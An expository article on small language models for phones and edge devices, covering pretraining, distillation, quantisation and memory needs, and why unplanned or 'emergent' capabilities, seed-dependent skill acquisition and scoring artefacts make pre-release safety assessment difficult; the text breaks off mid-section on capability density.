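# Unanticipated capabilities in small language models and the limits of safety assessment

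## Small language models and how they are made

A language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next, using numbers called parameters that are set during training. A small language model is one that fits on a phone, a laptop or a single graphics card, which today means roughly fewer than 30 billion parameters. The best-known models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run in data centres on hardware their providers control. Small models can run on the user's own device or on a company's local equipment, which engineers call edge deployment. They cost little to run, work without an internet connection and let private data stay on the device.

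Developers and outside researchers sometimes find that a small model has an ability that nobody designed, expected or tested for. This makes it harder to decide whether the model is safe to release, because people write tests only for the abilities they have thought of. The difficulty starts with how these models acquire their abilities.

### Pretraining

Most of what a language model can do goes back to pretraining. Developers cut a very large collection of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and have the model guess each token from the ones before it. Each guess is a set of probabilities, one for every token in the vocabulary. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the right token had a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69; if it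 had 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6. For a text of T tokens the total is

L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})]

The program adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers L, then repeats this with the next batch of text until it has processed billions or trillions of tokens.

Predicting text well often depends on arithmetic, translation or programming, although the formula refers to none of them. For example, a model that can add will find the most likely token after "17 + 25 =" more easily than one that cannot. Similarly, being able to translate helps a model predict the English version that follows a French sentence, and knowing how to program helps it continue code with an open bracket. Training favours any regularity in the text that lowers the penalty, so a single objective produces many skills.

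Developers steer this process rather coarsely, by choosing the text. In its model card for Gemma 4, a family of open models released in 2026, Google DeepMind lists web documents in more than 140 languages, code, mathematics and images as training data, and says the mathematical text teaches logical reasoning and the handling of symbols. The training data does not always closely match the intended use. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment*, surveyed 68 small models from 24 organisations and noticed that many of the training sets contain code, although programming is not a priority on phones. They suspect that developers include code because they believe it improves reasoning. If so, the models gained some programming ability as a side effect of efforts to improve their reasoning.

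After pretraining, a model can do little besides continue text. In a second stage, called instruction tuning, developers train it on example conversations so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines certain requests. Many recent models also gain a "thinking mode" at this stage, in which they write out a chain of reasoning before answering.

### Parameters, active parameters and the seed

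A dense model uses every parameter to produce every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many interchangeable blocks, and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. One of the larger Gemma 4 models has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion for any one token. The number of these active parameters largely determines the model's speed. Google DeepMind compares its speed to that of a 4-billion-parameter model, but the device still has to hold all 25.2 billion parameters in memory.

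The smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, also make parameter counts harder to compare. The "E" stands for "effective", because Google DeepMind's headline figure leaves out lookup tables that hold a large share of the parameters. Each layer of the model fetches a short entry from these tables for each token. E2B has 2.3 billion effective parameters and 5.1 billion in total; E4B has 4.5 billion and 8 billion.

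Training also involves chance. The parameters start as random numbers, and the program usually shuffles the training data. Both depend on the random seed, a number the developer gives the random number generator at the start. Two runs with the same code and data but different seeds end with different parameters, so any finished model is one of many that the same process could have produced.

### Routes to a small model

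The simplest way to make a small language model is to train it from scratch on far more text than its size would seem to justify. A rule of thumb called the Chinchilla law recommends about 20 tokens per parameter as the best use of a fixed training budget. Lu and colleagues found that recent small models are typically trained on far more than this, with over 1.5 trillion tokens. Their most extreme example is Alibaba's Qwen 2 with half a billion parameters, which was trained on 12 trillion tokens when the rule suggests 10 billion. This makes commercial sense because the developer pays for the extra training only once, while a smaller model needs less computation every time a device runs it.

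Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". These outputs may be texts the teacher has written or the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the correct token alone.

Pruning removes individual weights, entire layers, or attention heads (the components that relate one token to others) from a trained model. Developers usually train the pruned model further to recover lost performance.

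Quantisation keeps all of a model's parameters but stores each one less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16. Developers can do this after training, or they can simulate the rounding during training so that the parameters adjust to it. Google offers versions of Gemma 4 made the second way and claims that they perform almost as well as the originals.

Finally, fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a narrower set of data to fit it for one job. This can make a small model good enough to replace a big one, though it does not reduce a model's size. In an article IBM published about its own small Granite models, an engineer at the advertising firm Ogilvy describes tuning small image models on a client's brand material so that their output fits the brand.

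The routes differ in how much of the original ability they preserve, and developers combine them freely without always disclosing which ones they used. Android Authority's *I tested Google's upcoming Gemini Nano 4* (2026) describes E2B and E4B as distilled, but Google DeepMind's own *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) does not mention distillation. The Next Web's *Apple's real AI story isn't Siri* describes similar confusion over Apple's newest models, with some coverage saying they were "distilled from Gemini" and some saying they contained no Google technology. An outside assessor may therefore be unable to find out whether a small model was distilled from a teacher model, let alone what that teacher could do.

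### How much memory a model needs

Phones are short of memory, and this is the main reason for all the shrinking. The space that the weights take up is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 4 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each needs 4 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 8 billion bytes, or 8 GB, of memory. At 4 bits each, it needs 2 GB. This difference determines whether the model can run on a phone. An iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves only about 6 GB for any single app, according to the start-up PrismML, cited in The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*.

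PrismML has taken compression close to its limit. *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B that averages 1.125 bits per weight. At 16 bits per weight, the original takes up 54 GB. At 1.125 bits, its 27 billion weights should take up 3.8 GB, and PrismML reports 3.9 GB. A model near the upper end of the "small" range now fits on an expensive phone, although by the company's own measurements it loses about a tenth of the original's benchmark performance.

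Published memory figures for the same model can differ because they include different things. For E4B at 16 bits, the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* gives 9.0 GB and Google's developer documentation gives 17.9 GB. The first figure is the formula's result for the 4.5 billion effective parameters alone. The second also includes the lookup tables and an allowance for overhead. A running model also needs memory for intermediate results from the text it has processed so far, and this grows with the length of the text. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis avoids having to choose which parameters to count. Its *Consumer Inference Systems* comparison of models on phones defines a model as small if it fits into 8 GB after quantisation, with those intermediate results included.

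### The small models of late 2026

Gemma 4 E2B and E4B are open-weight models, which means that anyone can download, alter and run them. They are also the basis of Gemini Nano 4, Google's model for Android phones, which has a "Fast" version built from E2B and a "Full" version built from E4B. Android Authority's *Gemini Nano 4 is finally here with Samsung's latest foldables* (2026) reports that Nano 4 first reached the public in July 2026 on Samsung's folding phones. By the end of August, Google listed seven phones that support it. E2B also runs on much less powerful hardware. Google measured it at 8 tokens per second on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer popular with hobbyists, compared with about 50 on a current high-end phone.

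Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models are the other very common family. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in March that the versions with 9 and 4 billion parameters led all models under 15 billion on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images. Apple has two on-device models, a dense one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, of which between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. The newest model is LFM3-1.7B, which the American company Liquid AI released on 27 October. It takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits per parameter. On the company's own benchmarks, reported by ASCII.jp (2026), it beats the five times larger Qwen3.5-9B at calling external tools (71 points to 63) but scores well below it on difficult science questions (63 to 80).

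Models of this size have improved quickly. The Gemma Team reports that E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model with more than ten times as many effective parameters. The comparison somewhat favors E2B, because it writes out its reasoning before answering and the older model did not. On a long-context test of operations on a large graph, where neither model wrote out its reasoning, E2B scored 4 and the older model 33. Still, E2B is now clearly ahead on competition mathematics and programming.

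Devices mostly use these models for routine tasks such as summarising text, setting reminders, taking dictation, sorting mail and reading handwriting or charts from photographs. IBM suggests using them to schedule deliveries, analyse patient records behind a hospital's firewall and monitor factory machinery for early signs of failure. Small models also increasingly operate other software. Google's demonstration app for Gemma 4 includes what the company calls "agent skills", such as Wikipedia search and interactive maps. Developers can write and share further skills, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 puts free agentic AI on your phone*. When they do, Google no longer decides which tools the model can use.

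### What a safety assessment consists of

Before releasing a model, a responsible developer assesses whether it is safe. Broadly, the assessor lists the dangerous abilities and behaviours the model might have, tests for each, and uses the results to judge whether to release the model and under what conditions.

The Gemma Team tested Gemma 4 models for sexual content involving children, dangerous content such as instructions for causing real-world harm, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It used automated and human evaluations, and switched off the filters that normally catch bad output so that the results would reflect the models themselves. It reports few policy violations at any model size. Google DeepMind says it shares such models only when confident that "the benefits significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". For the most advanced models, developers also keep lists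 of dangerous abilities, such as giving real help with biological weapons or breaking into computer systems. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is one example, and the Gemma Team says it upholds the framework's commitments.

These two sorts of list call for different tests, because a model's capabilities are separate from its tendencies. A capability is something the model can do when prompted, trained or equipped in a stated way. Even for a trivial task such as counting letters, whether a model can do it may depend on the prompt. When Android Authority's reviewer asked a preview of Nano 4 Full how many r's there are in "strawberry", it answered two, but it answered correctly when he capitalised the R. A tendency is what the model is inclined to do in a given kind of use. Counting policy violations mostly measures tendency, because it shows how often the model produces forbidden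 material when asked. A model that reliably declines to explain how to make a poison may still be capable of explaining it, and anyone can try to train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

The Gemma 4 model card also lists intended uses, but Google DeepMind notes that this list "is not comprehensive" and covers the uses that the developers considered while building the models. A list of feared abilities is limited in the same way, because nobody can test for an ability that no one has thought of. Pretraining favours any skill that helps to predict the text, so the finished model may have abilities that are not on the list. It is then released to devices where its developer can hardly monitor or recall it.

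## What "emergent" and "unanticipated" mean

Researchers often call the unplanned abilities of language models "emergent", but mean different things by it. Some mean that the ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Others mean only that nobody designed it, and a few reserve the word for cases where training has given the model a new internal organisation. A safety assessor, however, mostly needs to know whether anyone responsible for the model expected the ability.

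### A sharp rise with scale

The most widely used definition comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper measures size by the number of parameters and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. In its examples, scores stay close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller models' scores would have predicted that the larger models would fail too.

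Arithmetic is the standard example of emergence. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of short sums and multiplications until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Google's LaMDA models improved at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that on three-digit addition alone, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

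Experts have also misjudged what a larger model would be able to do. On a test called Word in Context, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one solved example. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture was the cause and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

By this definition, the smallest models in a comparison have no emergent abilities, because an emergent ability is one that they lack. A phone model can still have emergent abilities when compared with even smaller models. The lowest threshold that Wei and colleagues list is 40 million parameters, for adding eight-digit numbers with the intermediate steps written out. But people who call a phone model's ability emergent usually mean that nobody built it in, and they are rarely comparing the model with a smaller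 one.

Du and colleagues propose replacing size with pretraining loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Small models can therefore have emergent abilities, since a small model trained on enough text can reach a lower loss than a larger one trained on little. But the definition still compares models, and it doesn't address whether anyone anticipated the ability.

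### Discovered, not designed

An explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the abilities of a new model as "discovered, not designed". Engineers choose the structure of the network and the algorithm that adjusts its parameters. They do not enter facts, such as that apples grow on trees, or rules, such as that the verb "bring" needs an object, but the trained model has learned both. In this sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, whether the network is large or small. "Emergent" must have this meaning in the phrase "emergent abilities of small models".

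This sense of "emergent" covers too much. It makes forming plurals as emergent as finding flaws in software, although every developer expects a language model to form plurals. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, distinguish two readings. In the first, an ability is emergent if nothing in the training data could have taught it. They know of no evidence that such abilities exist, and researchers lack a method for tracing an output back to everything in the data that might have contributed to it. In the second, an ability is emergent if the data did teach it but the developers were unaware of this. In that case, they remark, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Their example is ChatGPT's chess. It produced plausible but often illegal moves, as one would expect given how many chess transcripts are online.

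Rogers and Luccioni meant to counter claims of emergence, and their account of where abilities come from is persuasive, but it gives safety assessors little reassurance. If a model has learned something dangerous from web text without its developer knowing, the ordinary source of that ability does not make the model safer. The developer also cannot check by reading the training data, because no team could read trillions of tokens.

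### A new internal organisation

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses a stricter definition of emergence. In physics, a system has emergent properties when a new and simpler description predicts its behaviour without the underlying detail. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to calculate how it flows, without tracking the molecules. A language model would meet this definition if a small number of internal variables explained what it does, so that a researcher could ignore the individual weights. Neither a surprising answer nor a jump in a test score shows that such variables exist. A computer program that works only once its last component is in place also improves abruptly, but this is not emergence.

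One of Krakauer and colleagues' candidates is OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which no one had shown it. Scale played no part in this. Krakauer and colleagues are still cautious, because a later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics" and there is only weak evidence that the model uses it to predict moves. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and note that researchers have yet to apply it to most of the 137 emergent abilities in Wei's catalogue.

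*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also interprets abrupt changes in very small models as a genuine reorganisation. The changes occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Krakauer and colleagues would want evidence of the mechanism as well as these measures of the models' output.

Finding the mechanism behind an ability would help an assessor, since it might show where else the ability applies. But the ability can do harm before anyone finds the mechanism. Someone who gets working malware from a model can use it whether the model relied on a compact internal theory of software or a set of unrelated heuristics.

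### The metric objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) is the best-known challenge to emergence in the scale sense. It argues that many of the sharp rises in measured performance come from how researchers score answers, while the models themselves improve smoothly.

Suppose a task has an answer of k tokens, and the model gets each token right with probability p. Under exact-match scoring, the answer counts only if every token is correct. If the errors are independent,

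exact-match accuracy ≈ pᵏ

Now let p improve steadily, for an answer of 10 tokens:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When per-token accuracy rises somewhat, from 0.80 to 0.95, exact-match accuracy increases more than fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.60. A model that gets half its tokens right would most likely score zero on a 100-question test, and an assessor might conclude that it cannot do the task.

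To relate this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows, following a power law (N/c)ᵃ with a negative exponent a. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of p, this gives p = exp(−(N/c)ᵃ), and raising it to the power k produces a curve much like the published ones. They acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, but they only need the approximation to reproduce the shape of the published results.

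They then tested the idea on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact-match scoring showed a jump on the longer answers. When they instead counted how many tokens needed to change to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With a larger set of test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance under exact-match scoring.

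"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the original examples. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there had appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple-choice scoring also creates a threshold, because the model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities it had given to the options, the jumps disappeared.

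Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact-match scoring can hide gradual progress, but called this an incomplete explanation because the jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require long answers. The threshold in multiple-choice scoring partly accounts for those jumps. Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. If a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. That is a fair criticism of the alternative measure, but small gains per token can still produce a steep rise in correct answers.

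Other results are harder to explain by scoring. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), scored models on two broad knowledge tests by the probability they gave to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise abruptly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that training runs that differ only in their random seed fall into separate clusters even on a continuous measure. By contrast, Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Scoring therefore seems to explain many of the published jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues claim no more than that, and state that language models may have emergent abilities.

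### A smooth curve is not a forecast

Even if every jump became smooth under a better measure, new capabilities could still surprise assessors. CSET points out that researchers devised the smooth measures after discovering the jumps. Someone who already knows that larger models can add three-digit numbers can go back and find a quantity that was improving all along. To predict the jump before the larger model exists, they would have to choose the task, find the right quantity, and know what value of it means success. This is easy for the table above, but it is much less obvious what to measure to predict when a model will be of real help in planning an attack with a biological weapon.

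The most often cited success is OpenAI's prediction of some of GPT-4's results from models that used a thousandth of the compute. Rogers and Luccioni note that the developers knew in advance which evaluation they were predicting and had specifically worked to make scaling predictable. On BIG-Bench tasks that no one had planned for, researchers sometimes could not extrapolate even from a model with half the compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs of small models, but the researchers had again picked the ability beforehand.

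Human forecasters are not reliably better at predicting a model's capabilities than extrapolation from performance curves. CSET describes a forecasting competition in which researchers in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. Their next round of forecasts was much more accurate. In both rounds, however, the organisers told them which tasks to forecast.

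The strict scores still matter in practice. A program that is nearly right is of little use to someone who needs a working one, so an ability often becomes useful or dangerous when whole answers start coming out correct. A gradual improvement can still surprise a developer who tracks only the strict score.

### When a capability is unanticipated

People have long described emergence partly in terms of surprise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a distinction that Ganguli and colleagues drew in 2022 between the general improvements researchers expect from larger models and the capabilities that surprise their designers. But surprise depends on what the observer already knows, and Krakauer and colleagues reject it as a sign of emergence. In a safety assessment, however, what the assessor failed to expect is what matters, so the definition should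 explicitly refer to the assessor.

Whether a capability is unanticipated depends on the assessor, the date and the tests used. A model's capability is unanticipated if nothing the assessor knew at that date, including the test results, led them to expect it. Expecting a capability means thinking it likely enough to consider when deciding on release.

The date matters because researchers can learn more about what a model can do even if the model hasn't changed. For example, they discovered that asking a model to "think step by step" could make it much better at mathematics without further training. An assessor who tested the same model before that discovery would have underestimated it, whereas missing the improvement today would be an oversight.

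An assessor may not anticipate a capability because no test covered it, or because the model failed a test whose questions or prompt were badly chosen. Adding a test would help in the first case, while the second requires fixing the existing test.

Under this definition, an emergent ability is not necessarily unanticipated. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply with scale, but anyone who had read the GPT-3 results would expect the next model of that size to be able to do it. An ability can also be unanticipated without being emergent, if it improves smoothly from one model to the next but no one was measuring it.

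A careless assessor will encounter more unanticipated capabilities than a careful one, because "unanticipated" describes the assessment as well as the model. The claim that a small model "has unanticipated capabilities" is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies whose expectations are meant.

An assessor can judge how serious a surprise is partly by how long it lasts. Ronald and Sipper (2001), who studied emergence in artificial life and robots, observed that people are easily surprised. They proposed asking how hard it is for an observer who knows a system's design to reconcile that design with its behaviour. If a short explanation removes the surprise, the assessor probably overlooked something. A more careful assessor might also have missed a capability that still puzzles specialists after they have studied the model.

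### Hard cases

Suppose the team that pretrained a model knows that its data contained a lot of code, and a phone maker builds a mail assistant on the model without knowing this. The phone maker would not anticipate that the assistant can write programs, but the original team would expect it. Rogers and Luccioni's second reading of emergence covers only what the developers were unaware of, so it would miss this case. Such surprises are likely to be common with small models, because one company often adapts a model that another has trained. They are also the easiest kind to prevent, since the original team already has the information and only needs to pass it on.

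Known skills can combine into a capability nobody considered. Suppose an assessor has confirmed that a phone model can read handwriting in photographs, search a photo album and send mail. Together, these skills might let it find a password on a photographed note and send it to a stranger. That capability is unanticipated if the assessor thought only about the separate skills. There is evidence that such combinations can be predictable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) examined models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that skills appear in a fairly stable order during training. It also found that the models' internal representations could be used to predict how performance on composite tasks would develop, without testing those tasks. But someone first had to name the composite tasks. Twenty skills make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and most of those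 will never occur to anyone.

Another difficult case is an ability that everyone knows about but expects only in larger models. In early work, training models to follow instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more, and it made models of 8 billion or fewer worse. Wei and colleagues report that another team soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion parameters and a different architecture. They also list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. An assessor who treated the earlier thresholds as fixed would have known about these abilities but ruled them out for the smaller model. They would then be unanticipated in that model, even though they were known in larger ones. Wei and colleagues warn that the scale at which an ability appears can change, so their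 results don't justify skipping a test because a model is small.

An unexpected failure is different from an unanticipated capability. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" is doing a task badly. Failures can be dangerous, for example if a model misreads the dose on a prescription, but assessors look for them by checking how reliably the model does its intended job. To look for unanticipated capabilities, they have to ask what else it can do. The two can be hard to tell apart when a model does something unwanted. Suppose a mail assistant deletes messages that it should have sorted. If its developer knew that it could delete mail, the incident reveals only an unexpected tendency. If the developer believed that it could not, the incident also reveals an unanticipated capability.

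## Why size does not fix which abilities a model acquires

If a developer trains a small model twice and changes only the random seed, one copy may acquire a skill that the other lacks. Developers can also use better training text or longer training to give a small model skills that earlier models had only at much larger sizes. Size still limits the facts a model can store far more than the procedures it can carry out.

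### The same model, trained many times

Researchers who plot ability against size usually train one model per size, so they can't tell how much of a result is luck. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers (the kind of network behind nearly all language models) from scratch to do addition. They trained 200 models at each size, each with a different random seed. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a model could pass only if it had learned a method that works on longer numbers than it had seen.

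No run succeeded at the smallest sizes. Once the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, the runs split abruptly into a group that did well on the longer sums and a group that failed. The share of successful runs then grew gradually with network size. Someone who trained only one network of each size would have missed this gradual change and might have reported a sudden jump at whatever size their run first succeeded.

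Zhao and colleagues take the smallest size at which any run succeeds as the minimum capacity for the skill. That size is well below the one at which most runs succeed, so a threshold based on single runs is likely to be too high. Adding capacity also did not always make success more likely. On a counting task with 250 seeds, widening the network without adding layers lowered the share of successful runs over part of the range before raising it again.

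Exact-match scoring might have created the two groups artificially, so the researchers also scored each answer by its highest per-token loss, which changes continuously as a model improves. The runs still formed two groups.

Training a full-sized language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random numbers. They then trained the whole network on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture, although an appendix mentions only 20 seeds per mixture for some runs.

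When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero because they did not give a valid answer. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Above 20%, every run scored about 25% or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level when MMLU questions made up 10% of the text. Again, the two groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

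This is weaker evidence than 80 complete training runs would be, because all the copies started with the same parent model's knowledge, and the groups differed mostly in whether a model had relearned the answer format. Still, it shows that two copies of a real language model can be trained with the same data and settings and end up differing in whether they have a skill.

In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn English statements into questions. Every practice question fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, or move the main one. Only the second is correct English. It turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the first produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" With six layers, most of the 80 runs got all such sentences right and some got all of them wrong. A model that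 had learned either rule would score about 100% on a test made of sentences like the practice questions, so an assessor who used only that test would have thought the models were identical.

The difference in MMLU performance isn't visible in the training loss. Across the 80 seeds of the language-model experiment, the losses formed a single smooth cluster, even though MMLU scores were split.

### What changes when a skill appears

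Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models at the moment they acquired a skill. They used Pythia, a set of open research models whose developers saved 154 checkpoints, or snapshots, during each training run. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size.

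In one of their tests, models had to complete a repeated sequence. The prompt was the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and a model passed if it gave 9 the highest probability as the next token. All ten models with 160 or 410 million parameters passed by the end of training, but only some of the smaller models ever did. The models that passed learned the skill at different times, and larger ones learned it earlier on average. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

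The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their weights roughly evenly. Afterwards, one head concentrated on the previous token and another on the matching place in the earlier sequence. Together, these two patterns are enough for the model to continue a repeated sequence.

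To test whether the patterns caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues gave the same text to the checkpoint just before the jump and the one just after it. They copied the attention weights of selected heads from the later model into the earlier one and left everything else in the earlier model unchanged. With 16 heads patched, the earlier model recovered most of the difference in performance. The recovery is somewhat inflated because they had picked the heads whose patching most raised the correct token's probability. But the experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could already use the right information, and that its main problem was not attending to the right positions.

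Similar jumps appeared in three other skills: repeating a phrase from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people in a sentence is the recipient. Most runs lacked the last skill even at around 124 million parameters.

Whether a model "has" a skill can also depend on the example used to test it. All ten of the 410-million-parameter models completed the sequence above. But when Baherwani and colleagues compared several examples of the copying task, they kept only the models that solved every example, and they reported results for seven. The jumps also came at different times for different examples.

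Baherwani and colleagues suggest that larger models find the right patterns more reliably because they have more heads, each of which searches independently. In their tests on artificial tasks with known correct patterns, adding heads helped, and on one task a network divided into 128 tiny heads learned quickly. On another task, heads that small slowed learning, probably because each had too little room for the information it needed. How a developer divides up the parameters can therefore matter as well as how many there are.

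The length of the text also made a large difference. In one task, each new cell in a row depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With rows of 512 cells, the network made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct cells, it began to improve after about 100 steps. The network already had enough parameters for the task, but it had not learned the pattern without this help.

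### One run in ten

Suppose one training run in ten gives a model of a certain size some particular skill, and 20 developers each train such a model independently. If p is the chance for one run and n the number of runs, the chance that at least one model has the skill is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

With seven runs, it is more likely than not that at least one model has the ability. But an assessor who tests only one of the models has a 90% chance of finding nothing, and one who tests five still has a 59% chance. A few failures are therefore poor grounds for concluding that models of this size lack the ability. The 88% is the chance that at least one model in the group has it. The chance for each model is still 10%, and its developer can test whether it has the ability.

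The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but many small models are not independent of one another. If 20 companies fine-tune the same parent and its skills carry over unchanged, they count as one run, and the chance that any of them has the skill is 10%. In the Qwen experiment, copies of the same parent did not always have the same outcome, but two layers in each copy had been overwritten with random numbers, which is a far more drastic change than ordinary fine-tuning.

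Even models trained separately may be less independent than they look, because developers use similar text and methods. Suppose nobody knows whether this common recipe can produce the skill, and there is a 50% chance that it never does and a 50% chance that it does so in one run in five. Each model's average chance of having the skill is still one in ten, but the chance that at least one of 20 models has it is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰), or about 49%.

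The one-in-ten rate is invented, and measuring a real rate would require training a deployed model from scratch dozens of times. The largest Pythia model that Baherwani and colleagues studied has less than a fifth of the effective parameters of Gemma 4 E2B, Google's smallest current phone model. They say it is an open question whether their results hold for larger models and more sophisticated skills.

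The toy experiments show that the seed alone can determine whether a model acquires a skill, and they offer a plausible explanation of how. They do not measure how likely a model that runs on a phone is to have any particular skill. They suggest that chance matters less for a given skill as models grow, since every run at 160 million parameters could complete the repeated sequence. A model with several billion parameters will almost certainly have such elementary skills. If chance still matters at that size, it probably affects harder skills that the model is barely able to learn, which are also the ones an assessor is most likely to be unsure about.

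### Better text and longer training

Developers have far more control over data than over luck. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, describe a model's loss on the answers to test questions with a formula that has separate terms for size and data:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are positive constants that researchers estimate from a series of small models. Training on more text shrinks only the second term, so a model of a given size cannot get below the first, however long it trains.

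*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* proposes that an ability appears once a model's loss drops below a certain value. If so, a small model trained on enough text can acquire the ability, provided the lowest loss it can reach at its size is below that value. Otherwise, more of the same text won't help. Xiao and colleagues expect better data, algorithms and architectures to increase α, which would lower that minimum loss for the same number of parameters.

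Simplifying the training text can also make a small model more capable. In *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024) asked whether tiny models fail at new tasks because they are small or because ordinary English is too complex for them. They kept only passages of web text and books in which almost every word appeared on a list of about 21,000 words from transcripts of speech to children. They trained 36 models with 1 to 165 million parameters and tested them on tasks they had not been trained for, such as judging grammar or choosing the likelier cause of an event. The table gives the average accuracy on eight such tests for their largest model, trained on 22 billion tokens of simplified text, and for ordinary models from the Pythia family and Meta's OPT family.

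| Model | Ordinary tests | Tests in simple vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified text, 165 million parameters | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| OPT, 350 million | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Guessing | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Muckatira and colleagues conclude that their model performs as well as ordinary ones six times its size. This holds against Pythia, but the OPT model that matches theirs is only about twice as big. All the scores are also fairly close to chance. The result still helps show that a model's size matters relative to the breadth of what it has to learn. On ordinary English, the same model had no advantage over a Pythia model of its own size.

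Wei and colleagues predicted in 2022 that once researchers had discovered an ability in large models, further work might bring it to smaller ones. Xiao and colleagues have since tried to measure how fast this happens. They define a model's "capability density" as

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

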